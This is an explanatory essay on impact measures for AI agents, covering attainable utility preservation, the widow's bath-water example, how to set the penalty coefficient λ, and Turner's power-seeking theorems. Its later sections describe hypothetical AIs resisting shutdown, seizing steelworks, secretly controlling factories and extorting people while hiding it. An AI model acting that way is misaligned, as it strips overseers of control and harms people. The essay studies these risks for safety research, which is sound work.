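Hobson also suggested a simpler rule, that the robot must not knowingly affect large amounts of energy in a predictable direction. The robot could then reshuffle a well-shuffled pack of cards, even if the order of the cards turned out to have huge consequences. Like a comparison of probabilities, the rule would also let the robot ignore its chance effects on the weather but forbid it to start a hurricane on purpose. Hobson called the proposal a rough sketch and said he wouldn't be surprised if nothing like it worked.

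Armstrong replied that people's idea of "similar enough" doesn't follow such physical quantities. People who just need a liquid may accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, but a widow accepts no substitute for water from her husband's last bath. Hobson's rule protects the reactor because an explosion would release a great deal of energy, but it doesn't protect the widow, because her grief wouldn't.

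Her grief does have some physical effects. She may cry, or get rid of the robot. If what people want depends on the state of their brains, two physically identical situations can't differ in what people want. So the second premise is false if it is about every physical detail, and it has to be about only the details that the measure responds to.

Responding to the traces isn't enough to distinguish harm from benefit, however. Another widow might long to be rid of the bath water but be unable to bring herself to pour it away. If the robot kicks over her bucket, she also cries, and her life may change just as much. A measure based on the size of these changes gives the same penalty in both houses, although the first woman has lost something precious and the second is relieved. To treat the cases differently, the robot would need to know whether each woman welcomes the change.

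The robot could also look for signs of what people want. People tend to keep precious things in cabinets and seldom leave them in a plain bucket that somebody might trip over. The robot could conclude that the water is probably unimportant, and it would usually be right. But it would be inferring preferences from its surroundings, which is a form of value learning, so its impact measure would no longer be value-agnostic in the strong sense.

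### Urgent tasks and cheap caution

Even if the measure gives the same number in both houses, the rest of the agent's reward may lead it to act differently in each. In an example from Krakovna that Armstrong accepted, there is a fire at the other end of the pool and the robot's task is to put it out. Its designers can set λ low enough that saving the building outweighs the penalty for kicking the bucket, just as making the omelette outweighed breaking the eggs.

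This solution accounts for how urgent a task is, but not for the difference between bath water and tap water. A robot that delivers parcels to both houses has the same task reward and the same λ in each. The designers could change the task reward to penalize spilling the bath water, but they would have to know about the water beforehand, and impact measures are meant to cover what designers fail to list.

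Turner also replied that the robot can simply go around the bucket. According to Turner, kicking the bucket into the pool would change the attainable utility of most auxiliary reward functions, so a reasonably farsighted AUP agent would avoid it, and there is no real risk in *not* kicking a bucket. Armstrong accepted this for the original example, but said that a robot sometimes has to do the equivalent of kicking the bucket, and that a robot that never does so will never do anything.

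Whether caution is good enough depends on how much task reward it gives up. Suppose going round the bucket loses the robot 4 units of reward, the widow's bath water is worth 1,000 units to her, and tap water is worth nothing. A robot that always goes round wastes 4 units at each house with tap water. One that always kicks the bucket over loses a net 996 units at the widow's house. Always going round is better on average as long as more than one bucket in 250 is precious, so a robot that can't tell the buckets apart can still do well.

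Now suppose that going round loses 500 units, perhaps because the robot is carrying medicine that somebody needs soon. Whichever rule the robot follows, it does 500 units worse than the best choice at one of the houses. The argument therefore matters most when the task and the thing at risk are similarly important, and much less when a small detour protects something that might be precious.

Caution also needs a limit, or the robot could take a detour round every puddle, leaf and patch of dust. AUP doesn't have to protect all of these equally, because it averages over its auxiliary reward functions. A change that affects only a few of them gets a small penalty, so the agent can still act. Armstrong's claim that caution amounts to doing nothing therefore applies to a rule that respects every conceivable standard, but not to every cautious measure. However, a change to the bath water also affects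 only a few of the functions, so it gets a small penalty too.

### The yellow light

Before he wrote about the bucket, Armstrong had argued for the same conclusion more abstractly. In one version, researchers announce a low-impact AI that can only give four outputs. One turns on a green light, another a red light and a third a blue light. The researchers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war.

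Most people would say that the AI is low-impact if the last output turns on a light, but not if it starts a war. But a utility function could assign 100 points if no yellow light comes on in the room during the next hour, and an astronomically large loss if one does. By this standard, starting a nuclear war is harmless and turning on the yellow light is a catastrophe. Armstrong admits that this utility function is very stupid, but an AI that had low impact by the standard of every possible utility function would still have to avoid turning on the light.

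The trick works against any AI that does something, because whatever it does, someone can define a utility function that depends only on that action and ranks it as the worst possible outcome. Armstrong concludes that designers must choose which utility functions count, and that the choice has to reflect human values to some extent. He also gives a less artificial example, a benevolent utility function that puts far more weight on the present than on the future. Any delay is extremely bad under that function, so a cautious AI would rate very poorly for not breaking out and improving the world at once.

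Turner replied that this argument would also show that friendly AI is impossible, because for any friendly AI that does something, there is a utility function by which its actions are the worst it could have taken. An AI can be friendly to *us* without being friendly by every standard. Similarly, it doesn't need to have low impact according to a function invented to make its actions look bad. The designers choose the auxiliary reward functions, and they can leave out the one about yellow lights.

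Armstrong replied that he had always used "friendly AI" to mean an AI that is friendly to humans, and that in his experience designers need some human values to specify which utility functions are reasonable. Turner thought a very broad set of functions would work, including ones that simply reward the agent for staying switched on or for seeing blue pixels. An agent can pursue almost any goal better if it stays on and has plenty of resources, a pattern called instrumental convergence. Seizing a power station may therefore raise the agent's attainable utility under nearly all of these functions, which would make the penalty large even though none of them is defined in terms of power stations.

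Turner's reply defeats the abstract argument, which shows only that no AI can have low impact by every possible standard. The argument resembles the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, which prove that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. Learning methods still work, because the problems people have aren't a random sample of all possible ones. A commenter raised this similarity with Armstrong, who replied that the yellow-light function is indeed unreasonable, and that somebody has to define "reasonable".

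The bucket is a better example because it doesn't depend on a silly utility function. The widow's wish is ordinary, since many people keep things for sentimental reasons. Turner's broad set of functions is unlikely to protect her water, because kicking the bucket has almost no effect on whether the robot stays on or how many blue pixels it sees. Instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect that seizing power will affect how well the robot can achieve random goals, but not that destroying a keepsake will.

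### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described a conflict between three things people want from an impact measure. *Objectivity* means the measure doesn't depend on human values. *Safety* means it prevents any catastrophic plan. *Usefulness* means the agent can still do useful work. Shah first listed them in a comment on Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), where he called the last one "non-trivialness", and repeated the list in his newsletter in March 2019. He thought researchers were clearly aiming for objectivity and safety but had said little about usefulness.

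An impact measure can easily be objective and safe without being useful. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 for its task and earns 0 for doing nothing. Shah imagined a measure that gives a penalty of 2 to every policy except doing nothing. The agent will do nothing, and the formula contains no human values. Shah argued that this measure met nearly all the properties on Turner's original list, so the list needed a further requirement that the agent be able to do things.

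He also doubted that an AUP agent could do much. Turner's 2018 version of AUP used the effect of some accepted action as its unit of impact. Every other action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, which would change what the agent could attain, so the penalty might rule out all of those actions.

To show why objectivity is a problem, Shah used the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about remaining better than machines at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. Shah asked how an impact measure could allow AlphaGo without knowing that people don't care that much.

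Turner answered that a low-impact agent could win at Go while leaving people able to recover their position, for example by switching it off. The case would be different if a single defeat were a permanent disaster, but Turner didn't think human goals take this form. Another commenter replied that some might, such as the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering, which nobody could undo. Shah nevertheless agreed that his Go example was a bit extreme, and that designers could probably assume people don't have goals of that kind.

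The widow's attachment to her bath water has that form, on a small scale. A single spill loses the water for good, even if the robot is then switched off. The loss is small enough that Turner's defence of AUP may still hold for catastrophes, which mattered most to Turner. Shah also demanded that a measure alone rule out every way of causing human extinction, which raises separate questions.

Shah thought it would be hard to achieve all three aims together and expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two, but he didn't present this as a theorem. Turner asked for an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact, and said that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. He later wrote that Shah's three aims were "about right".

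On AXRP, Krakovna credited Shah with the stronger claim that a useful value-agnostic impact measure is impossible, and said she pretty much agreed. She mentioned the bucket as an illustration but wasn't sure how much she liked the example. Her agreement is significant because she helped invent relative reachability. She also said it isn't very important for a measure to be value-agnostic.

Whether the stronger claim is true depends on what "useful" means. If a useful measure has to forbid every harmful change and allow every harmless one, the bucket example shows that a value-agnostic measure can't be useful. But many devices are useful without meeting that standard. A smoke alarm goes off for burnt toast as well as for a burning house, and it is still worth having because a false alarm is a small nuisance compared with a fire. The argument limits how well a value-agnostic measure can distinguish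 harmful from harmless changes, but it doesn't establish how often the measure would confuse them or how serious the mistakes would be.

The SafeLife experiments show that an impact measure can help without distinguishing between what people want left alone and what they want changed. But the experiments test AUP only where people want things left alone, so they don't show whether it can recognise where people want change.

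### Some preferences, but not all

Armstrong and Krakovna ended their exchange in agreement. Krakovna returned to the idea of weighting states or auxiliary reward functions unequally, and thought an agent might be able to infer the weights from how people had arranged their surroundings, without asking anyone. In her view, an impact measure can contain human preferences as long as it needs less information about them than value learning in general does.

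Armstrong replied that they were "in full agreement". He thinks low impact requires some human preferences, because of cases like the bucket. But he doesn't think it requires all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. He had argued earlier that people disagree enormously about morality, but that almost anyone would advise a low-impact robot to spare the vases and ignore the convection currents in the room. Designers could therefore give a robot this advice without first deciding what a good world would look like.

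The bucket example shows that shared advice of this kind won't always be enough. The widow's neighbours may find her attachment strange and still agree that a robot should leave people's keepsakes alone. But the robot also has to know that this particular bucket holds a keepsake, and no general agreement about low impact includes that fact. Designers might supply the general rule once for every house, but the robot would still have to learn about the bucket from the widow or from what it can observe in her home.

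It is also unclear how much easier the smaller task would be. Armstrong, citing his own many failures in the area, suspected that defining which effects matter is much harder than the rest of designing a low-impact agent. In 2019, Daniel Filan similarly worried that an impact measure that works in the real world may need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge how good things are. He suspected that getting this description would take about as much human input as value learning, and that designers who had it could do value learning instead. He called this an impression rather than a belief.

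Lindner and colleagues also concluded, from their example of the chemical plant, that a deviation measure must take some account of whether an impact is good or bad. Designers could do this by choosing auxiliary reward functions that reflect what they value and treating losses differently from gains. But Lindner and colleagues point out that these functions would have to give sensible values in every situation the agent might meet, and that designers may misspecify them, just as they may misspecify the original reward. Adding values to the measure therefore brings back part of the problem that impact measures were meant to avoid.

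Another option is to let a different part of the agent's design deal with what people want. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses an extension of AUP as one of five components. The others reward the agent for deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth and doing its task. The weights are so far apart that a lower-ranked component can't outweigh a higher-ranked one. In such a design, the low-impact component doesn't have to recognise the widow's bath water if the robot reliably stops when she tells it to, but she would still have to notice where it was heading before it reached the bucket.

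## The penalty coefficient as a price on harm

Whatever baseline and deviation measure the designers choose, they still have to set the penalty coefficient λ, which determines how heavily impact counts against the task. It works as a price, because the agent can have any amount of impact if it gains enough task reward to offset the penalty.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two plans. Plan A brings a total task reward of *r*_A and a total impact of *d*_A, and plan B brings *r*_B and *d*_B. The agent prefers A if *r*_A − λ*d*_A is greater than *r*_B − λ*d*_B, which rearranges to

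*r*_A − *r*_B > λ · (*d*_A − *d*_B)

The agent therefore accepts an extra impact of *d* whenever it gains more than λ*d* in task reward. With λ at 10, it accepts an extra impact of 0.3 for a gain of 3.1 but not for a gain of 2.9.

λ also converts units. If the designers multiply every task reward by ten, the agent maximises 10*r* − λ*d*, which equals 10 · (*r* − (λ/10) · *d*). It makes the same choices as if they had left the reward alone and divided λ by ten, so nobody can tell from the number alone whether a λ of 0.5 is strict or lenient. Turner and colleagues had to allow for this in their 2022 experiments, where an episode continued after the agent reached its goal. The agent could now collect the goal's reward at every remaining step for the same penalty, so they multiplied the task reward by 0.004. This has the same effect as multiplying λ by 250, so their λ of 0.01 was as strict as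 a λ of 2.5 would have been with the original reward.

Rescaling the harm matters in the same way. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent explores a small world with holes. When the experimenters lowered the harm value assigned to falling into a hole, they needed a larger penalty coefficient to get similar behaviour.

### When no price works

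Suppose a household robot can gain 2 units of reward by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. The shortcut has an impact of 0.4 and the detour an impact of 0.1. The penalty prevents the shortcut only if 0.3λ is greater than 2, so λ must be above about 6.7. The robot should also make an omelette, which is worth 2 and has an impact of 0.4. It will cook only if 0.4λ is less than 2, so λ must be below 5, and no λ both prevents the shortcut and lets the robot cook. But if the omelette is worth 50, the robot will cook at any λ below 125, and the designers can choose any value between 6.7 and 125.

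In general, one λ can allow a wanted change and prevent an unwanted one only if the wanted change brings more task reward per unit of impact. The shortcut brings 6.7 per unit, while the omelette brings 5 if its reward is 2 and 125 if its reward is 50. The designers could raise the omelette's reward from 2 to 50 just to make the robot cook, but with λ at 10, the robot would then accept an impact of up to 5 to make the omelette, instead of up to 0.2.

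### One price for unequal harms

As with the chemical plant's poison and oxygen, any two harms of the same measured size get the same penalty for a given λ. Suppose a robot clearing a desk earns a reward of 1.5 for every sheet of paper it shreds, and shredding any sheet has a measured impact of 0.1. With λ at 10, the penalty is 1 per sheet, so the robot shreds both yesterday's newspaper and the only copy of someone's will. With λ at 20, the penalty is 2 per sheet, so it keeps both.

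To penalize changes to the will more than changes to a newspaper, the designers need a second coefficient. A penalty of λ₁*d*₁ + λ₂*d*₂, with one coefficient for wills and another for newspapers, is equivalent to a deviation measure with unequal weights. Setting separate coefficients therefore takes the same knowledge of what matters to people as setting the weights.

A fixed coefficient also penalizes the hundredth unit of harm no more than the first. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) proposes penalties that rise faster than the harm. In one version, the penalty is the square of the harm, so a harm of 10 carries a hundred times the penalty of a harm of 1. In another, a gain of *x* counts as ln(*x* + 1) and a loss of *x* counts as e^*x* − 1. The agent then needs a gain of about 4.6 to make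 up for a loss of 1, and a gain of about 594 to make up for a loss of 2.

An agent with this second rule would hardly ever accept a serious harm for the sake of its task. But the rule is even more sensitive to units than a fixed penalty coefficient is. If the designers measure the loss in units half as large, a loss of 1 becomes a loss of 2, and the gain needed to offset it rises from 4.6 to 594. Somebody has to choose the scale for each kind of harm. Smith and colleagues suggest that a person could specify it or the agent could find it by value learning.

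### How researchers choose λ

Krakovna and colleagues used their hidden performance score to tune λ for relative reachability, so the designers' preferences entered the method through tuning. If the designers had preferred the shortest path and not minded a box in the corner, the same search would have favoured a λ too small to protect the box. Tuning with the score is a fair way to compare penalties, since each one appears at its best, but it doesn't show how well a penalty would work for designers who have no such score.

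Tuning can use less information than this. The future-task experiments used the highest λ at which the agent could still do its task, a rule that needs no check for side effects. In the example with the omelette worth 50, this rule gives a λ just below 125, and the vase is safe even if nobody thought about vases. If the omelette is worth 2, the rule gives a λ just below 5, and the robot breaks the vase. The designers won't know that this λ is too low unless they look at what else the robot did and recognise the broken vase as a loss.

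The highest workable λ can also make the agent too cautious at other jobs. With λ at 124, even the detour's impact of 0.1 brings a penalty of 12.4, so the robot won't cross the room for a reward below 12.4.

Turner and colleagues likewise suggested in 2019 that designers could lower λ until the agent is effective. In the gridworlds where their AUP agent has to reach a goal, they could work out the upper limit on λ beforehand. The episode ends at the goal, after which the agent can't earn anything under any auxiliary reward function. It therefore loses all of its attainable utility by finishing, and dividing by SCALE turns this loss into 1. The agent gets 1 − λ for finishing, which is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. When λ is above 1, this is negative and the agent never finishes. The limit comes from the episode ending and from the choice of 1 as the reward for the goal (a reward of 10 would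 make the limit 10), and has nothing to do with harm to crates or people.

A λ that suits one setting may be useless in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of fixed coefficients between 0.3 and 1,000 in five simulated environments, with a penalty on safety violations instead of impact. Agents still earned more than 75% of the reward they earned without a penalty at coefficients up to 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

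### Lowering λ step by step

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that it is safe to start with a high λ and lower it, because the range of values between those where the AI does nothing and those where it does something dangerous may be very narrow. In their example, designers lower λ a million times without any effect, then skip the safe range on the next step.

Lindner and colleagues point out that lowering λ in steps of a fixed size can miss the useful range every time. Suppose the omelette is worth 3, and the robot cooks it without breaking the vase only if λ is between 6.7 and 7.5. The designers start at 20 and go down by 2 at a time. At 8 the robot spares the vase but won't cook, and at 6 it cooks but breaks the vase. The values that Krakovna and colleagues tried would also have missed the range, since they go from 10 straight to 3. Smaller steps would find it, but the designers don't know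 in advance how small the steps have to be. In a simulation they can go back after a bad trial, but a powerful AI in the real world may do permanent damage in the first one.

When the omelette is worth only 2, lowering λ in small steps doesn't help either. The shortcut becomes worthwhile when λ falls to 6.7, before the omelette does at 5. Designers who keep lowering λ until the robot cooks will therefore end up with one that breaks vases.

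Armstrong and Levinstein's more basic worry is that there may be no safe range. If people find out that an AI has done anything, they may report and comment on it, which could influence economic policy or future AI development. An AI that can predict these effects may have no useful plan with a low impact. Naiff and Goel also regard the use of the penalty as an open problem, even with a correct measure of impact.

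Armstrong and Levinstein cap the task reward, which offers some protection. If the reward is at most 1, and doing nothing gives a reward of 0 with no impact, the AI will never accept an impact above 1/λ. With λ at 10, that limit is 0.1. They describe the penalty as having no upper bound, but in their first formula the impact is a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. If λ is below 1, the penalty for even the largest possible impact is smaller than the maximum task reward.

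### Limits instead of prices

Designers could instead set a limit on impact and let the agent get as much reward as it can within that limit. Krakovna and colleagues think such a constraint works well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but is too inflexible in general. The shortcut and the omelette each have an impact of 0.4, so any limit that lets the robot cook also lets it break the vase. A penalty can deter the robot from breaking the vase while still letting it cook, if the omelette is valuable enough.

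On the other hand, a price can rule out sensible compromises. Suppose an agent has three plans:

| Plan | Task reward | Impact | Net reward, λ = 8 | Net reward, λ = 10 | Net reward, λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Drastic | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

No value of λ makes the moderate plan the best. When the designers lower λ past 10, the agent switches from doing nothing to the drastic plan, however small their steps are. With a limit of 0.6, the agent would choose the moderate plan.

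Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen when the options are continuous. In their example, the aim is to minimize cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* below a limit. The best *x* lies between the two ends of the range, but with a fixed penalty on sin *x* instead of the limit, the answer is at one end or the other, whatever the coefficient.

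A limit on impact has to apply to every run, not just to the average. If the agent in the table is allowed an average impact of 0.5, it can toss a coin to choose between doing nothing and the drastic plan. This earns it 5 on average, more than the 4 it gets from the moderate plan, but it carries out the drastic plan half the time.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make designers more accountable. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Engineers who lower λ from 7 to 6 can record the change as routine tuning, even though it lets the robot in the earlier example break the vase. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be better when a requirement is a preference that can give way to other aims. To choose between a penalty and a limit, designers must therefore decide which harms are negotiable, and they can't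 learn this from a measure that gives a will and a newspaper the same score.

### Letting λ adjust itself

A Lagrange multiplier is a price that enforces a limit. Suppose the designers want the most task reward possible with an impact of at most *D*. After each run with a measured impact of *d*, a program updates λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (*d* − *D*))

Here η sets how fast λ adjusts. λ rises when the impact is over the limit and falls when it is under. If λ settles at a positive value and small changes in the limit have smooth effects, that value is the task reward the agent would gain per unit if the designers relaxed the limit slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". Lindner and colleagues note that designers can likewise read the λ of an impact penalty as a means of communicating a limit to the agent.

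Adjusting the coefficient during training can save a lot of trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to perform its task with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable fixed coefficient took seven training runs, whereas the adjustable one can solve the problem in a single run.

However, λ may not settle. Suppose the robot with the shortcut has a limit of 0.2, η is 10 and λ starts at 0. Each trip through the vase has an impact of 0.4 and raises λ by 2, so λ reaches 8 after four trips. The robot then takes the detour twice, and since the detour's impact is only 0.1, λ falls to 7 and then to 6. At 6 the shortcut is worthwhile again, so λ returns to 8 and the cycle repeats. The average impact over the cycle is 0.2, as the designers asked, but the robot breaks a vase on every third trip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of such oscillation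 and describes more elaborate updates that reduce it, but they can't give this robot a third route with an impact between those of the shortcut and the detour.

With automatic adjustment, the designers no longer choose λ, but they must choose the limit *D*. This limit uses the same measure of impact, so it still treats harms alike if their measured impact is equal. Overman and Bayati instead raise λ when they observe a loss and lower it otherwise, to keep losses near a target rate, but somebody must first define what counts as a loss.

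### λ as doubt about the task reward

According to Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper, λ loosely represents how far the designers believe they may have misspecified the task reward. They would set it to 0 if they trusted the reward completely and set it high if they had serious doubts.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) develops this idea mathematically for a different kind of penalty, which applies when an agent's behaviour departs from that of a trusted reference policy. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the task reward has a correlation of *r* with the true reward. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sets out the result, the coefficient should be

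λ = σ · √(1 − *r*²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the task reward. With a perfect correlation, λ is 0. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.6σ, and even with a correlation of 0.99 it is still 0.14σ. The formula also takes care of the units, since multiplying the task reward by ten multiplies σ, and therefore λ, by ten as well. In the experiments in *Correlated Proxies*, penalties of this kind improved performance under the hidden true reward in every environment. To use the formula, however, designers have to estimate how well the task reward tracks a true reward that they can't write down. That is a judgement about values, though a much smaller one than a full description of them.

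In Turner and colleagues' 2022 paper, λ depends on how soon the agent will learn the true reward. Their formula weights a state's average reward by (1 − *p*) and its average attainable utility by *p*, the agent's chance of learning the true reward at each step. Dividing by (1 − *p*), and subtracting the attainable utility of the baseline state, which the agent can't influence, gives

average reward − *p*/(1 − *p*) · (average attainable utility lost compared with the baseline)

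The coefficient λ is therefore *p*/(1 − *p*). If the designers expect to tell the agent the true reward after ten steps on average, *p* is 0.1 and λ is about 0.11. If they expect to take a hundred steps, λ is about 0.01. A longer wait calls for a smaller λ because the agent incurs the penalty at every step until it learns the true reward, so the penalties add up over more steps.

Designers could work out this λ from their timetable, without deciding how bad it is to break a vase. They also wouldn't need to convert units, because both terms are in units of true reward. But the averages still depend on how likely the designers think each reward function is. Suppose breaking the vase reduces attainable utility by 20 under the functions that involve vases and by nothing under the others. If the designers give the vase functions a probability of one in ten, the average loss is 2. If they give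 them one in a thousand, the average loss is 0.02, and the agent has a hundredth as much reason to avoid the vase at the same λ.

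## Whether it is enough to block catastrophes

An impact measure that can't tell an heirloom from an ordinary object might still keep an AI from causing a war. People disagree about which objects matter, but a nuclear war or a deadly pandemic would ruin almost everyone's plans. Designers who want to rule out only disasters of that size may therefore need to know very little about what anyone values, as long as they accept that the agent will sometimes destroy an heirloom. Alex Turner accepted this tradeoff when he introduced an impact measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP) in 2018. He wrote that with a safe impact measure, even an extremely intelligent agent with the wrong goals would do small bad things instead of big ones.

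### Turner's argument from power

In *Reframing Impact*, an essay series he finished in 2020, Turner calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. Some events are catastrophes only for agents with strange goals. If an agent cares only that nobody ever ties a shoelace, the first tied shoelace is a catastrophe for it. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for nearly every agent, whether it wants to raise children, build red cubes or stay alive, as a trout does.

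Turner thinks most human catastrophes are like the asteroid. As long as people keep control of the future and have energy, time and skill, they can usually make new things to value, and a bad event in one place doesn't cancel the good elsewhere.

He also thinks an AI would rarely cause such an event for its own sake. In Turner's later summary of the argument, an agent without an "evil" goal seems to have a reason to hurt people only if doing so makes it more able to achieve its own goal. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might take over steelworks that people are using, or stop them from switching it off. Turner's *catastrophic convergence conjecture* holds that if an agent's goal doesn't match ours, the best way to pursue it tends to be catastrophic because it involves seeking power.

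The conjecture allows exceptions. An agent with a mistaken goal is harmless if doing nothing is the best way to achieve it. An agent whose goal is to make people suffer is dangerous for a reason other than power, and an AI that mismanages an electricity grid might accidentally set off a nuclear war.

If the conjecture is true, designers could prevent most catastrophes by penalizing an agent enough that gaining power isn't worthwhile. Suppose an AI has three possible plans. It can make ten paperclips a day, make ten a day while secretly controlling factories that could produce millions, or take over the factories and make the millions. The penalty should leave only the first plan worthwhile, even though the second makes no more paperclips than the first.

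Turner first considered using the agent's ability to stay switched on as a stand-in for power, since money, copies of itself and control over its operators all help an agent survive. But a clever agent might become much better at its task without changing its measured chance of survival. He therefore proposed penalising the agent for becoming more able to earn its own task reward:

penalty = λ · max(*V*ₐ − *V*_∅, 0) / *C*

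Here *V*ₐ is the most task reward the agent could expect to collect from the next step onwards after taking action *a*, *V*_∅ is the most it could expect after doing nothing, and *C* is how much task reward it gives up by idling for one step. Suppose *C* is 4. If the agent makes a paperclip with a machine it already has, *V*ₐ equals *V*_∅ and the penalty is 0. If it takes over a steelworks and this makes *V*ₐ 4 higher than *V*_∅, the penalty is λ.

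Turner tried this version in Correction, the gridworld where the model-free agent had left the off switch alone only when λ was too high for it to finish its task. The new agent left the switch alone at any λ above 0.125, and the penalty no longer applied to finishing the task. This result is promising, but it comes from one very small gridworld.

At the end of the series, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. If it was true, he thought there was an 85% chance that an agent that really didn't seek power would avoid catastrophe. The chance that both hold is therefore about 60%. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

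### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Part of Turner's case rests on mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state *s* as the average reward per step that an agent could obtain from it under many possible reward functions, leaving out the reward for *s* itself:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[*V*_R(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*_R(*s*) is the maximum discounted reward available from *s* under reward function *R*, and E is the average over reward functions. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, because it can only get the reward of its one state. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3.

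In the main example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left with one state it can stay in, or enter one on the right with two. Counting the off state, it could remain forever in any of four states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and the off state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues prove that at least half of all such rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raises this to at least three-quarters, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

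The 2019 theorems assume a finite world and an agent that observes it completely and follows the best possible policy. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. The 2022 paper drops several of these conditions. It covers agents that choose imperfectly, if changing their reward function or a similar setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

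Neither set of theorems shows that an AI would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that there is a large gap between seeking power and disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems will care so little about anything else that they would disempower humanity to gain power.

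Thorstad also shows how much the theorems depend on how the world is described. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as practically the same, then the number of states on each side of a choice is a poor guide to what the agent will do. That also weakens the argument that agents avoid shutdown, which relies on such a count.

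He adds that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't show how it will behave with the rewards it actually has. For example, a robot rewarded for taking the shortest path will break a vase in its way, even though Turner and colleagues suggest that most reward functions favour leaving the vase intact at first, since breaking it removes options.

Even if these objections fail, the theorems support only part of the case for Turner's penalty. They give a reason to expect agents with many different goals to seek power. The case also relies on the claim that agents that don't seek power won't cause catastrophes, which the theorems don't address.

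Turner has since moved away from some of this work. He now thinks the essays and the 2019 paper wrongly treat reward as the agent's goal. In training, reward adjusts a neural network a little at a time, and the finished network may not have reward as its goal. He calls the focus on optimal policies misleading, though he still likes the theorems and thinks the 2022 paper is more likely to apply to real systems. By September 2024 he was no longer very pessimistic about the technical side of aligning advanced AI.

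Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raised a related objection while the series was still being published. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, he pointed out that designers normally add an impact measure to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. This does little good if the trained model ends up with a goal that differs from the loss. He thought it would be more useful to check how a model works internally, for example whether its planning serves some people's values much better than others'.

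### Catastrophes without a gain in power

Krakovna wasn't convinced by the conjecture either. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could be disastrous without anyone taking over the world. She imagined a laboratory AI rewarded for designing new viruses. If it accidentally lets one escape, the virus could kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses. Turner's penalty would be zero for the pandemic, but it would apply to reading biology textbooks, because they make the AI better at its job.

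Turner was mainly concerned with extremely capable AI. He argued that such a system would realise that breaking vases gets it into trouble, so it would behave well as long as people had power over it. This is a reason to expect fewer deliberate harms, but the virus escaped by accident. Shah, who liked the conjecture, thought researchers should mainly try to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes intentionally, rather than guarantee that they never make mistakes. On this view, the penalty covers only some catastrophes, and designers need other safeguards for the laboratory.

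Krakovna also objected that a penalty based on the agent's own task reward can't prevent ordinary side effects, even in principle. If a robot's task is to cross a room, breaking a vase doesn't affect how well it can cross the room later. She preferred random auxiliary rewards, which might at least register the loss. Turner agreed that his new version of the penalty would do badly in SafeLife, but thought random rewards were easier for a superintelligent agent to get around.

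A disaster can also leave people's abilities intact. One commenter worried that an AI might extort people by causing extreme suffering, which might take very little physical change. Turner replied that people would want to switch such an AI off, so AUP would discourage the plan unless the AI was sure of keeping it secret. But he regarded protection against temporary harms as a bonus, not the main purpose of an impact measure.

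Turner's definition of catastrophe, which counts only lasting losses of people's ability to get what they want, contains a value judgement. If an AI tortures a thousand people for a week and they then recover completely, that ability may be the same as before. Most people would still call the week a catastrophe. A designer who uses this definition has decided to leave the prevention of such suffering to some other safeguard.

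### Small changes that add up

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that a disaster would come as a single large event. In the scenario he found most likely, AI makes the world change faster and faster until people can no longer follow what is happening. They have to rely on AI systems to get anything done, and gradually lose the ability to choose their future. But people would also want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage new risks, all of which change the world a great deal. Christiano asked in what sense the bad outcome had a higher impact than this help.

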